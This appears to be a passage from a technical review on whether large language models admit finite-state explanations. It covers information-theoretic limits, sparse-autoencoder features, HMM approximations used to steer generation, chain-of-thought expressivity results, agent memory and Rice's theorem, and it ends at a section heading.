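The curves that Chen and colleagues fitted to unequal splits imply that the two parts of a 1,000-token passage share roughly 700 bits. A machine would need about 2⁷⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁰, states to store that much. Even if some errors were accepted, the number would still be unmanageable. A machine with a million states can store only 20 bits, so on average it would need at least 680 more bits than an ideal predictor to encode the second part. That is about one bit per token, so it would typically give the correct token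 half the probability that the ideal predictor would. The limit on memory therefore rules out small automata even as fairly rough approximations, whereas the argument from belief states is much weaker once small errors are allowed.

Chen and colleagues compared whole passages instead of pairs of tokens. This matters because distant tokens can depend strongly on each other even when the source has finitely many states. Chen and colleagues give the example of a source that picks one token at random and repeats it forever. Any two tokens then determine each other completely, even a million positions apart, but each half of the text reveals only which token the source picked, and an HMM with one state per token can produce it. Many earlier studies measured how much one letter or word reveals about another at a given distance, and took a slow decline as a sign of long memory.

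Lufkin and colleagues extended the measurements to much longer texts in November 2026. They used four open models, 500 old books and 500 scientific documents, with up to about 131,000 tokens from each document. The shared information followed a power law over a thousandfold range of lengths, with exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for the books and 0.56 to 0.63 for the scientific documents. For the books, ten times as much text therefore had about four times as much shared information. Each doubling of the context made the next words easier to predict, with no sign that the gain would stop.

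They also let the two passages differ in length. Whenever they multiplied both lengths by the same factor, the shared information grew by nearly the amount that the power law predicts. This is stronger evidence than a straight line on a graph, which many kinds of data can produce. When they shuffled chunks of the earlier text but left the chunk next to the predicted passage in place, the earlier text became less useful for prediction, so the order of distant text matters as well as which words it contains.

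The law does not hold for program code or for formal proofs written in the language Lean, where no single power law fit the gains from doubling the context. In code, the gain stayed about the same up to roughly 1,000 characters and then declined. In Lean proofs, the gain was largest at a few hundred characters.

### How much a model has to store

Chen and colleagues use their measurements to derive how fast a language model's memory must grow with text length. A model can use earlier text only through what it has stored, such as an RNN's memory vector or the keys and values that a transformer keeps for each token. The information it can carry forward is therefore at most proportional to how many numbers it stores, plus a small term for the latest token. If the shared information grows like *L*^β with the length *L*, the model's memory must grow at least that fast to use all of it.

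A transformer meets this requirement because its memory grows in proportion to *L*. A fixed-size RNN, like any other finite automaton, does not. Past some length, it has to discard useful information. In tests on 4,096-token passages from old books, a GPT-2-style transformer with 355 million parameters predicted worse than a recurrent Mamba model with 790 million early in the passages, but about as well near the end.

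The theorem gives a rate of growth, so it can't tell us the length at which a particular model runs out of memory. Extrapolating the curves of Chen and colleagues to a million tokens gives roughly 100,000 bits of shared information. A single recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid can store nearly a hundred times as much, so real recurrent models probably fall behind because they use their memory inefficiently, as Mamba did in the phone-book test. The state diagram becomes impossibly large, as with copying, but the theorem doesn't rule out a compact explanation, because 100,000 bits fit into a small file.

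### What the measurements can establish

These figures all depend on the models used to produce them. Lufkin and colleagues call their measure a proxy, because the difference between a model's two scores need not equal or even bound the true mutual information. A model that uses distant text poorly will give a low estimate of the information in it. Chen and colleagues got lower values for long passages with DeepSeek V3 and a smaller Llama model than with their main model. They expect a perfect predictor to give a higher exponent than any they measured. The figures are therefore more likely to understate the case against small automata than to overstate it.

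The models have also already learned a great deal from their training data. If that data included Dębowski's endless list of bits, seeing those bits again in a text would not improve a model's predictions. The measurements therefore count mainly what is specific to each document, such as its characters, terminology and argument.

No measurement can confirm the conjecture for texts of unlimited length, because an HMM with enough hidden states could produce the same curve up to 131,000 tokens and level off beyond that. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* says it is unclear how anyone could verify the law for language as a whole. Language models have since made it possible to test much longer texts, but these are still finite. The data therefore cannot rule out a finite-state source, but they indicate that it would have far too many states to list.

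### Nested clauses

The best-known argument against finite-state models of language is about grammar and needs no measurements. In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that English is not a regular language because its clauses can nest. "The rat the cat chased ate the malt" has one clause inside another, and "The rat the cat the dog bit chased ate the malt" adds a third inside that. A sentence that begins with *n* subjects in this way needs *n* verbs to finish. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, each value of *n* needs its own state, and English grammar sets no limit on *n*, so no finite number of states is enough. Dębowski describes Chomsky's target as the finite-state models that the psychologist B. F. Skinner advocated.

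One reply is that people don't nest clauses that deeply. In 2007, the linguist Fred Karlsson examined 119 examples of multiple nesting from seven European languages. None of the written examples went deeper than three levels, and speech had practically no multiple nesting at all. A finite automaton can handle nesting with such a limit. Suppose it has to track whether the subject of each unfinished clause is singular or plural. Up to three unfinished clauses give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 combinations, so the automaton needs at most fifteen copies of the states it uses for a simple clause.

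Chomsky's side can answer that the limit comes from human memory, not from the grammar of English. This is much the same dispute as whether a context window makes a language model a finite-state machine, and Savitch's argument applies here too. A grammar in which a clause may contain another clause is shorter than fifteen copies of the same machinery, even if no one nests clauses beyond three levels. A language model also has to respond to whatever its users type, including program code whose brackets nest more deeply than any clause in Karlsson's collection.

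In ordinary prose, though, nesting accounts for little of what a predictor has to remember. Choosing among fifteen combinations takes fewer than four bits, while the parts of a 1,000-token passage share roughly 700. Most of those 700 bits probably concern the passage's subject. A novel can introduce a character in its first chapter and bring her back in its twentieth without any nested clauses, so a limit on nesting does not reduce what a reader may need to recall. Dębowski's argument rests on this kind of repetition, not on syntax, and whether repetition and syntax are mathematically connected is still an open problem.

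## What do finite abstractions of large models leave out?

Passages of text share too much information for a small automaton to reproduce everything a language model does. Finite descriptions can still capture part of what a model does, and researchers have built several kinds. Some list the patterns that a model's activations respond to, and others approximate the whole model with a hidden Markov model of a few thousand states.

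### Features that trigger one another

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) analyzed a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. The neurons were poor units of explanation. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept spread over many neurons as a direction in activation space.

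A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions. It approximates each activation vector *x* of the first network as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant vector, the *d*s are fixed directions, and the *f*s are numbers, zero or above, that depend on *x*. Training penalises the error of the approximation and also the sum of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero. A few directions out of thousands then account for each vector. Bricken and colleagues call each direction a feature and the whole set a dictionary. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

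Because the model has only one layer, each active feature directly raises the probabilities of certain next tokens. If the software draws one of these tokens, that token can activate another feature, which raises the probabilities of other tokens, and so on. The paper compares such groups of features to finite-state automata. The smallest group has one node, the feature for base64, which is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. This feature makes further base64 more likely, which activates the feature again.

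A group with two nodes, each a feature, produces names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, which programmers often use for constants. One feature fires on the words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely. The other fires on underscores and makes a word in capitals more likely. After ARRAY, the first feature is active and the software samples an underscore. The underscore activates the second feature, the software samples MAX, and the first feature is active again. Tamil works similarly, because the tokeniser splits most Tamil characters into two tokens, and the model alternates between a feature for the first half and one for the second.

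The machine for HTML, the code behind web pages, has four nodes:

- `<` activates a feature that makes tag names such as `div` more likely.
- A tag name activates a feature that makes `>` more likely.
- `>` activates a feature that makes line breaks and tabs more likely.
- A line break or tab activates a feature that makes `<` more likely.

One trip round this loop and part of another gives `<div>`, a new line with two tabs, and `<span>`. The diagram shows well which kinds of token tend to follow others. But a tag name can also lead to a token like `href`, which introduces a link's address, and Bricken and colleagues point out that the diagram does not describe what happens then. It also has no node that records which tags are still open, although each `div` has to be closed later.

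A less obvious omission is the mechanism that selects which machine applies. In old chat logs, `<` introduces a nickname, as in `<nickonia_> lol ubuntu ;)`, and activates a completely different group of features. Since `<` alone cannot determine which group it activates, the earlier text must do so through the attention heads. The arrows therefore depend on more than the current node and the next token, unlike the transitions of a finite automaton. The diagrams are better read as summaries of common sequences than as automata that the network runs.

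These features follow one another because the corresponding tokens do so in real text, not because the network learned them as a group. Bricken and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has generated, might produce features that have adapted to work together through the tokens.

### Does splitting stop?

These diagrams come from the dictionary with 512 features, and in larger dictionaries the nodes split. The single base64 feature becomes three in the dictionary with 4,096 features and many more in the one with 16,384. Of the three, one responds mostly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes readable text. The tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit never comes straight after a single-digit token. The digit feature reflects this by favouring digits as the next token much less than the letter feature does.

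Feature splitting can reveal real differences in what the model predicts. One large dictionary has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. In the dictionary with 16,384 features, the feature for "the" in machine-learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word, while the one for abstract algebra makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

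Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set more coarsely. They also consider the possibility that some features are continuous families of directions. In that case, a finite list may not describe these features uniquely, and there may be no correct number of features.

Part of the splitting may come from the method. Suppose a network has to represent 100 words in 100 subjects. It could use 200 features, one for each word and each subject, or 10,000 features, one for each combination. The training penalty favors combinations because fewer features are then active at once, so an autoencoder might find combinations that the network does not use. Bricken and colleagues think the network does use some of them, because a combined feature for "the" in physics text allows sharper predictions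 than two separate features, whose effects on the next token would simply add up.

The team trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each feature of the first. The median correlation between matching features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is evidence that the features are not arbitrary and that different networks learn similar ones, but it does not show that the list of features is finite.

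Even a fixed dictionary can describe a very large number of states. If ten of 4,096 features are active at a time, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ possible combinations. Features also vary in how active they are, and an automaton would have to divide those levels of activity into ranges. For a source like Mess3, whose belief states vary almost continuously, no choice of ranges would be exact.

### What the reconstruction loses

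The approximation leaves a remainder that no feature describes. Researchers can test how much this remainder matters by running the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4, run this way with a dictionary of 16 million features, performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found in the same year that a linear map from the original activation vector could predict about half of the remainder, so it is not just noise. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did. A bigger dictionary of the same kind may therefore never capture everything. Keeping the remainder as an extra term makes the account of the activations exact, but the explanation is still incomplete because that term is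 unexplained.

Bigger dictionaries also take a lot of compute to train. For a layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times that size, the autoencoder has about 20 billion parameters. Bricken and colleagues think training it could take more compute than training the model. They also regard it as an open question how to measure the share of a model that its features explain.

### Patterns for single features

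To interpret a feature, which is a direction in a model's activations, researchers have to work out what activates it. They usually give a language model some texts that activate the feature and ask for a description, but descriptions in ordinary English can be long and vague. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) instead uses patterns modelled on regular expressions, a compact notation that software can convert into finite automata.

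Their patterns have three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches every form of a word, and a field matches anything in a category, such as colours. A pattern can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or limit it to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m."

Boggust and colleagues note that this notation is not a regular language. Software can check an ordinary regular expression one character at a time, but deciding whether a word is about politics in a given sentence takes judgement. In their tests they used GPT-4o-mini for this, so part of each explanation depends on a second language model that nobody has explained.

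They tested the patterns on 100 features per layer from GPT-2 Small and from two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the patterns and the English descriptions, and also scored them. Clarity measures whether new text written to fit a description activates the feature. Detection measures how well the description separates texts that activate the feature from random ones. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits what the model writes when researchers turn the feature up. The average scores for GPT-2 Small were:

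| Measure | English, from marked passages | English, from lists of tokens | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the patterns are as accurate as English descriptions. That conclusion is fair for clarity, but on detection, faithfulness and the three other measures, the better of the two English methods has a higher average than the patterns for all three dictionaries.

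The patterns are also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better English method. When the explainer was given different sample texts for the same feature, it produced an identical pattern 34% of the time, while that English method never produced an identical description. In one study, 24 AI experts used the descriptions to write phrases that would or would not activate a feature, and they did at least as well with patterns as with English on nine of twelve features. The patterns' brevity sometimes misled them, though. Given the pattern for days of the week, many wrote just "Monday", but the feature fires strongly only on days within full sentences.

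A detection score of 0.81 is also weaker than it may seem. Suppose one text in a thousand activates a feature, and a pattern correctly classifies 81% of the texts that activate it and 81% of those that do not. Fewer than one in 200 of the texts that match the pattern would then activate the feature.

Describing all of the roughly 320,000 features in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries would cost about $65 by the paper's estimate. At 41 characters each, the patterns would fill about 4,400 pages. A reader could look up what activates each feature. But even perfect descriptions would omit how the features of one layer produce those of the next and how several active features together determine a prediction, much as a list of an automaton's states omits the transitions between them. They would also omit the remainder that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

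### Hidden Markov models that steer a language model

A hidden Markov model (HMM) has transitions between states, and some researchers train one to imitate a language model so that they can control the language model's output rather than explain it. Suppose a user wants a sentence that ends with "in the park". At each step, the software must calculate how likely each next token is to lead to that ending. A language model cannot compute this efficiently, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length.

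With an HMM the calculation is feasible. In the Ctrl-G system, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, the user's requirement becomes a finite automaton. To require the phrase "gets cold", for example, takes three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just found, and the whole phrase found. Working backwards from the end of the text, the software computes the probability of success from every combination of an HMM state and an automaton state. It then multiplies two numbers for each possible next token:

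the language model's probability for the token × the HMM's probability that the text will meet the requirement.

Without the second number, software can only block tokens that make the requirement impossible. One such program added "in the park" to the end of an unrelated phrase about a silhouette, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

The team applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They trained an HMM with 32,768 states and about two billion parameters on five million texts that the model had generated. When asked to continue stories using given phrases or within given lengths, Ctrl-G met the requirements every time, compared with 57% of the time for GPT-4. Human judges rated the quality of Ctrl-G's continuations 4.08 out of 5 on average, and GPT-4's 4.40.

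These scores do not show that the HMM could replace TULU2-7B. The language model still supplies the probabilities that make the text fluent, and the automaton guarantees that the text meets the requirement. But *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), which introduced the method that Ctrl-G extends, reports that the text improved as the HMM approximated GPT-2 Large more closely.

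### How much the HMM misses

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a hidden Markov model (HMM) loses when it imitates a language model. A good predictor should expect "season" or "game" after "they fired the coach after just one", but not after "they fired the employee after just one". An HMM that imitates GPT-2 Large gives nearly the same probabilities in both cases.

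A hidden Markov model with 32,768 states can carry forward at most 15 bits of information about the text so far, but the two parts of a 1,000-token passage share roughly 700 bits.

The number of states is only one limit on the HMM's accuracy. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also built a hybrid in which GPT-2 Large reads the text so far and sets the probabilities of the HMM's states, and the HMM predicts the rest. The hybrid's perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty) was 10–15% lower than the plain HMM's over whole continuations and 60% lower for the next token, a saving of about 1.3 bits on that token. With the same number of states, the HMM predicted better when GPT-2 set the state probabilities, so the plain HMM was evidently poor at inferring its state from the text. The hybrid is no longer a finite-state explanation of how the text determines the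 prediction, because it relies on GPT-2 to convert the text into state probabilities.

The closest comparison between HMMs and neural networks comes from HMMs trained directly on text. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on news sentences in chunks of 128 tokens. An ordinary HMM had a perplexity of 321, and a larger one that stored its transitions more compactly reached 190. A diffusion model, a neural network that generates text by removing noise in steps, had a perplexity of at most 40. The larger HMM therefore needed at least 2.2 more bits per token than the diffusion model, so it typically gave the correct token about a fifth of the probability that the diffusion model did, or less.

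The gap was much smaller when the text was split into single characters. The larger HMM, with 524,288 states, needed 1.57 bits per character, and the diffusion model needed at most 1.47. The chunks of text were only 256 characters long, so this test required hardly any memory of distant text.

Adding states to a hidden Markov model (HMM) improves its predictions, but each doubling helps less than the last. In one series of character-level HMMs, Zhang, Dang and colleagues doubled the number of states three times, from 4,096 to 32,768, which lowered the loss by 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09 bits per character. *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (2020) reports the same trend up to 65,536 states, and its HMMs still predicted worse than LSTMs.

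These HMMs are also fairly large. *Norm-Q* (2025), a paper on compressing them, uses one with 4,096 states to imitate GPT-2 Large. This HMM has 223 million parameters, more than a quarter as many as GPT-2 Large itself. About 206 million of them are the probabilities of each token in each state, so interpreting a single state requires making sense of 50,257 numbers.

### Newer models and longer texts

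*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) applies Ctrl-G to somewhat newer models, using it while training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems. The HMM steers a model towards phrases such as "try another way", so that the model practises kinds of reasoning it would otherwise rarely attempt.

To control the model's mathematical reasoning, the team fitted the HMM only to the model's answers to the training problems, because such reasoning differs a great deal from ordinary text. This gave better control, but the resulting HMM approximates the model on only one kind of input. Even on that input, steering with the HMM can work badly. In one example, the model correctly found the area of a triangle and then wrote nonsense until it produced the phrase "going back". The HMM's states probably carried too little information to distinguish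 a sensible route to that phrase from a senseless one.

Balcells and colleagues tested a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-9B, but only on artificial sources. Its average accuracy on letters from a known hidden Markov model is weak evidence about which states it would need for a novel or a computer program.

An HMM can imitate a model using only texts that the model has written, so in principle the method works even for models whose parameters are secret. No experiment described here used a model with more than eight billion parameters, or measured how the gap between the HMM and the original model changes over thousands of tokens. The imitation of GPT-2 Large used texts of 32 tokens, and the one for maths used answers of 500 tokens. Longer texts would be a harder test because an HMM can carry so few bits forward from one token to the next.

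The feature diagrams are also harder to complete for models with many layers. In a one-layer model, researchers can read off which tokens a feature makes more likely, but in a model with dozens of layers, most features affect the output only through later layers, where their effect depends on what else is active. An arrow from one feature to the next would then hold only in some contexts, and a complete diagram would have to specify which ones.

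## Do written reasoning and outside memory change the answer?

Everything a language model writes becomes part of its input. If it writes out intermediate results before answering, a process called chain of thought, it can read them back and use them. The theorems about which languages transformers can recognise cover only a single forward pass, so they leave out this use of text as memory.

### Running a machine in text

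Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can run any finite automaton by writing down each state in turn. On the PARITY string 1011, the network writes Even, Odd, Odd, Even, Odd, and then its answer. At each step, an attention head finds the next input symbol. A feed-forward layer then uses that symbol and the previous state, which is the token the network has just written, to look up the next state.

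To find that symbol, the head must match the number of states written so far with a position in the input. Attention computes averages, so a count *k* comes out as a fraction *k*/*j* whose denominator depends on the position. To remove this dependence, Merrill and Sabharwal's network also computes 1/*j*, treats *k*/*j* and 1/*j* as the coordinates of an arrow, and scales the arrow to length 1. The result depends only on *k*, so the head can match equal counts from different positions.

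The same method works for a Turing machine, which is a finite automaton with an unlimited row of cells, the tape. At each step the machine reads the cell under its pointer. That symbol and the machine's state determine what it writes in the cell, which way the pointer moves and which state comes next. The transformer never stores the whole tape. It writes one token per step, which records the new state, the symbol written and the move. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it works out what the current cell contains:

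1. Add up all the moves so far to find the pointer's position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the pointer was there.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the machine starts on cell 0, writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is now on cell 1. It was last there at its second step, when it wrote Y, so the cell contains Y. A cell the machine has never visited still has its original content. The machine's rules are in the network's parameters, and its tape is spread across the text.

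### What a given number of steps buys

Merrill and Sabharwal's results depend on how the number of written steps grows with the input length *n*:

| Written steps | What the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | only languages in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | only languages that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | all regular languages, but none that need more than memory proportional to *n* |
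| Polynomial in *n* | exactly the languages that a program can decide in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* reasoning steps is about 10 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which so few steps would help, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter limit, which places such transformers within TC⁰. A thousand steps would be enough to track five cups as they are swapped, which may be impossible in a single pass. With a number of steps proportional to *n*², a transformer can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

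These results assume log precision, and the constructions also need averaging hard attention and slightly modified normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find such solutions.

### Notes that the reader never sees

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, whereas these theorems are about accepting or rejecting them. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the probabilities of final texts, after software has deleted the written steps. The probability of a final text is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences of steps that could have produced it.

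A fixed-precision RNN can match only probabilistic automata that have one path per string, unless it can write intermediate steps, in which case it can match all probabilistic automata but nothing more. For example, Mess3 is a three-state source whose letters never reveal its hidden state. An RNN that writes steps can record a randomly drawn hidden state next to each letter and read it back before the next draw, so three states are enough. Predicting exactly from the letters alone still takes infinitely many states. Whether such a model has a small finite-state explanation can therefore depend on whether the explanation may include the written steps.

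The RNN gains no more than this because it cannot reread its earlier notes, so anything it needs later has to fit into its memory vector. A transformer can look back at all of its notes, and Nowak and colleagues prove that it can simulate any probabilistic Turing machine if its precision grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. An RNN would need precision that grows in proportion to the number of steps, because it stores the tape in the digits of its numbers.

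### Filler, summaries and hidden steps

Extra tokens help much less if they contain no intermediate results. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that add filler symbols, such as a row of dots, to the input before they answer. The filler lets a transformer do more calculations in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. With polynomially many filler symbols, transformers recognise exactly the languages in AC⁰ at fixed precision and exactly those in TC⁰ at growing precision. The type of attention doesn't matter, nor does the width of the network as long as each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. These results allow different parameters for each input length, provided a simple program can generate them.

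Other work reduces the amount of text that a simulation needs. If a transformer has to keep every step in its context, the context grows with the machine's running time, even if the machine keeps reusing the same few cells. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) gives a construction that needs a context only about as long as the memory the machine uses. An earlier construction also did this, but it wrote about as many tokens per machine step as the machine had cells. For a two-tape machine with a million cells, the new construction reduces this from about a million tokens per step to about 32, ignoring constant factors, with a network whose number of heads times its number of layers is 48. More heads or layers reduce it further.

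Summaries also keep the context short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) considers a model that ends each stretch of reasoning with a summary and continues from the summary alone. The network writes positions in binary and spreads the digits over many numbers in each vector, so rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 does no harm until the context reaches about 10³⁸ tokens. But the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the memory it simulates.

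Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying out digits and backtracking. With summaries, the networks reliably solved very hard puzzles. Networks of the same size that wrote one long chain failed beyond a certain context length. Making these networks larger helped, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made almost no difference. Summaries could also make a model easier to audit, because a person can read the short passage containing everything it carries from one stretch to the next.

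But the written steps need not include every step of the computation. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct a transformer that runs the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. If it runs the block ten times, it simulates ten machine steps per token, and only every tenth state appears in the text. An automaton built from the text would miss the nine states in between. Zhou and Lu describe the implications for practical models as conjecture.

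None of these constructions gives a single fixed-precision network that simulates every step of a Turing machine on inputs of any length. In some, the precision or the size of the network grows. In Li and Wang's, the parameters stay fixed, but how far back the heads look depends on how much memory the machine needs. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a fixed transformer with rotary encodings and fixed precision cannot do it, even with written steps. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but in a long enough sum the rotations repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the network cannot answer them all correctly.

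### Neurons for each state

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for automata inside GPT-2-style networks that had learned to write states. They used three tasks, each with 60 states:

- adding numbers on a clock with 60 hours;
- shuffling four objects, using only shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps, while adding on a clock with five hours;
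- shuffling five objects, with the same restriction on the shuffles.

The three automata are equally large, but a transformer probably can't solve the last task in a single pass for sequences of every length. Zhang and colleagues compared one-layer networks on sequences of up to 100 symbols. The transformer that wrote states learned all three tasks at every length tested. One that instead wrote meaningless pause tokens failed on longer sequences, which fits the results on filler.

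To find out which parts of a network determine the next state, the team replaced one part's activations with those from a prompt that led to a different state. The feed-forward layers mattered far more than the attention heads. In the 12-layer network they examined, the last feed-forward layer accounted for an average of 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

The next state depends on the previous state and the current symbol. With 60 states and 60 symbols, there are 3,600 such pairs, and 60 of them lead to each state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer to particular states, because those neurons responded mainly to pairs leading to those states. They could assign 80% of neurons one layer earlier and 39% two layers earlier. About 15% of the neurons in the last layer matched a state's 60 pairs without error.

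Two measures test whether these groups of neurons behave like states. Both use the overlap between the neurons that two prompts activate, which is the number active for both prompts divided by the number active for either. If one prompt activates neurons 1 to 4 and another activates neurons 2 to 5, the overlap is 3/5. Compression is the overlap for two prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction is 1 minus the overlap for two that lead to different states. The average score was 0.991. Vafa and colleagues use the same names for tests that compare a model's outputs instead of its neurons.

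That score is less conclusive than it looks because the next state is also the next token. Neurons near the output that simply make that token more likely would do well on both measures, however the network had worked out the state. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by putting false states in the text. The network still almost always wrote the correct next state when they changed only older states, but accuracy fell to 1.7% when they changed the latest one. An automaton whose state is the last written token should fail in the same way, because in these tasks two different states never lead to the same next state.

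A finite-state explanation fits these networks much better than it fit Liu and colleagues' PARITY networks, which probably counted 1s. Each written token now corresponds to one transition, so the automaton describes both the steps and the answers.

However, the fit depends on the training data. After training on examples with false states, the network was right 89.6% of the time even when the latest state was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention heads recover the true state from activations at an earlier position. If so, the last written token is no longer the whole state. After the network was trained on examples with missing states, its activations contained the next three states.

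The automaton also fails to describe how the transformers behave on longer inputs. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 20 symbols got 98% of sequences right at 21 symbols, 53% at 23 and none at 30, while an LSTM got every sequence right at these lengths. The table of transitions is the same at every length, so the transformers probably failed to find the right input symbol. The transformers that wrote out states were all GPT-2 models trained on artificial tasks, and ordinary written reasoning rarely labels states so clearly.

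### From a model to an agent

Written reasoning steps take up space in the context window, so the model is still limited by that window. The table that treats every possible window as a state already includes the windows that contain reasoning.

An agent is a model plus software that lets it use tools, read and write files, and sometimes call other models. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists what agents keep outside the context window, such as open files, temporary variables and partial plans. A coding agent can use these to resume its work after the window is cleared. The agent's state therefore has to include this outside memory, as in the formal definition in *Neural Paging* (2026). If the memory can grow with the input, the agent can simulate any Turing machine. Qiao and colleagues prove a similar result for agents built from fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple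 tools.

An existing model can fill this role. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), software keeps a string of unlimited length, and the model sees only a short window of it. The software adds the model's output to the end of the string and moves the window forward, so the model later reads what it wrote. The paper gives a prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applies all 2,027 rules of a machine that can run any program.

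Here, a finite list of 2,027 rules completely describes the model's own contribution. As long as the same window always gives the same output, testing each rule once is enough to show that the model will apply the rules correctly for any number of steps. Only the string is unlimited, and it is ordinary storage that anyone can read.

Several connected models still have limited memory unless they can store unlimited text or keep starting new copies of themselves. If ten models have bounded context windows and only exchange short messages, their number of combined states is still finite, roughly the tenth power of the number for one model.

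How an agent may use its memory also matters. In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) proves that an agent with a bounded window is Turing-complete if it can revise its earlier notes freely. Some common designs instead split a task into subtasks, finish each one before returning to the task above it, and never rewrite old notes. In Viriyasuthee's idealised version, such an agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. The stack has no size limit, but the agent is still much easier to analyse than a Turing machine. A program can always determine whether a pushdown automaton can reach a given state, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that a program can also determine whether two deterministic ones are equivalent. Letting the agent rewrite a file freely may remove both guarantees.

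### Rice's theorem

Some critics of interpretability research argue that nobody can ever fully understand a system that can run any program. They cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine in every case whether another program will ever finish. For any program, we can build an agent that simulates it and deletes a file only if the simulation finishes. A checker that could tell whether any given agent will ever delete a file could therefore tell whether any program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

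The argument does not apply to a model with a bounded window and no outside memory. Such a model has finitely many states, so a program could in principle search them all, although that search is far too large to carry out.

The theorem also doesn't rule out understanding a particular program, even one with unlimited memory. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but programmers regularly prove things about individual ones. For example, if an agent's software has no command for deleting files and no way to add one, the agent will never delete a file, whatever the model writes. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as its other answers are correct. It covers only what a program does, so it doesn't prevent researchers from finding which neurons a network uses to track a state.

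The critics are right about the narrower point that an explanation can reproduce every step of a system and still leave questions about its long-run behaviour that no general method can answer. Turing's problem arises even for a single system if that system can run any program, because its input can contain any program. Anyone with Schuurmans and colleagues' 2,027 rules knows exactly how each step of their system works, yet no program can determine, for every starting text, whether the system will ever stop.

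This can matter for ordinary requests. Suppose a user asks an agent to search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and send an email if it finds one. If the agent searches correctly and never runs out of memory, predicting whether it will ever send the email requires settling the conjecture, even for someone who knows what every neuron does.

A limit on storage makes all such questions answerable in principle if the description also covers whatever the agent interacts with, but the search would again be far too large in practice. A limit on the number of steps is more useful. If the agent must stop after a million steps, an auditor with a copy of its software and files can run the copy to find out what the agent will do with a given input, although each new input needs another run.

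## What can a claim to understand a model completely mean?

Interpretability researchers usually claim to understand one thing a model does, not the whole model. They still need a way to tell whether an explanation leaves anything out. They have tried comparing outputs, damaging parts of the network, swapping its internal states and proving theorems about it. Each method can certify something different about an automaton.

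### Removing parts of a network

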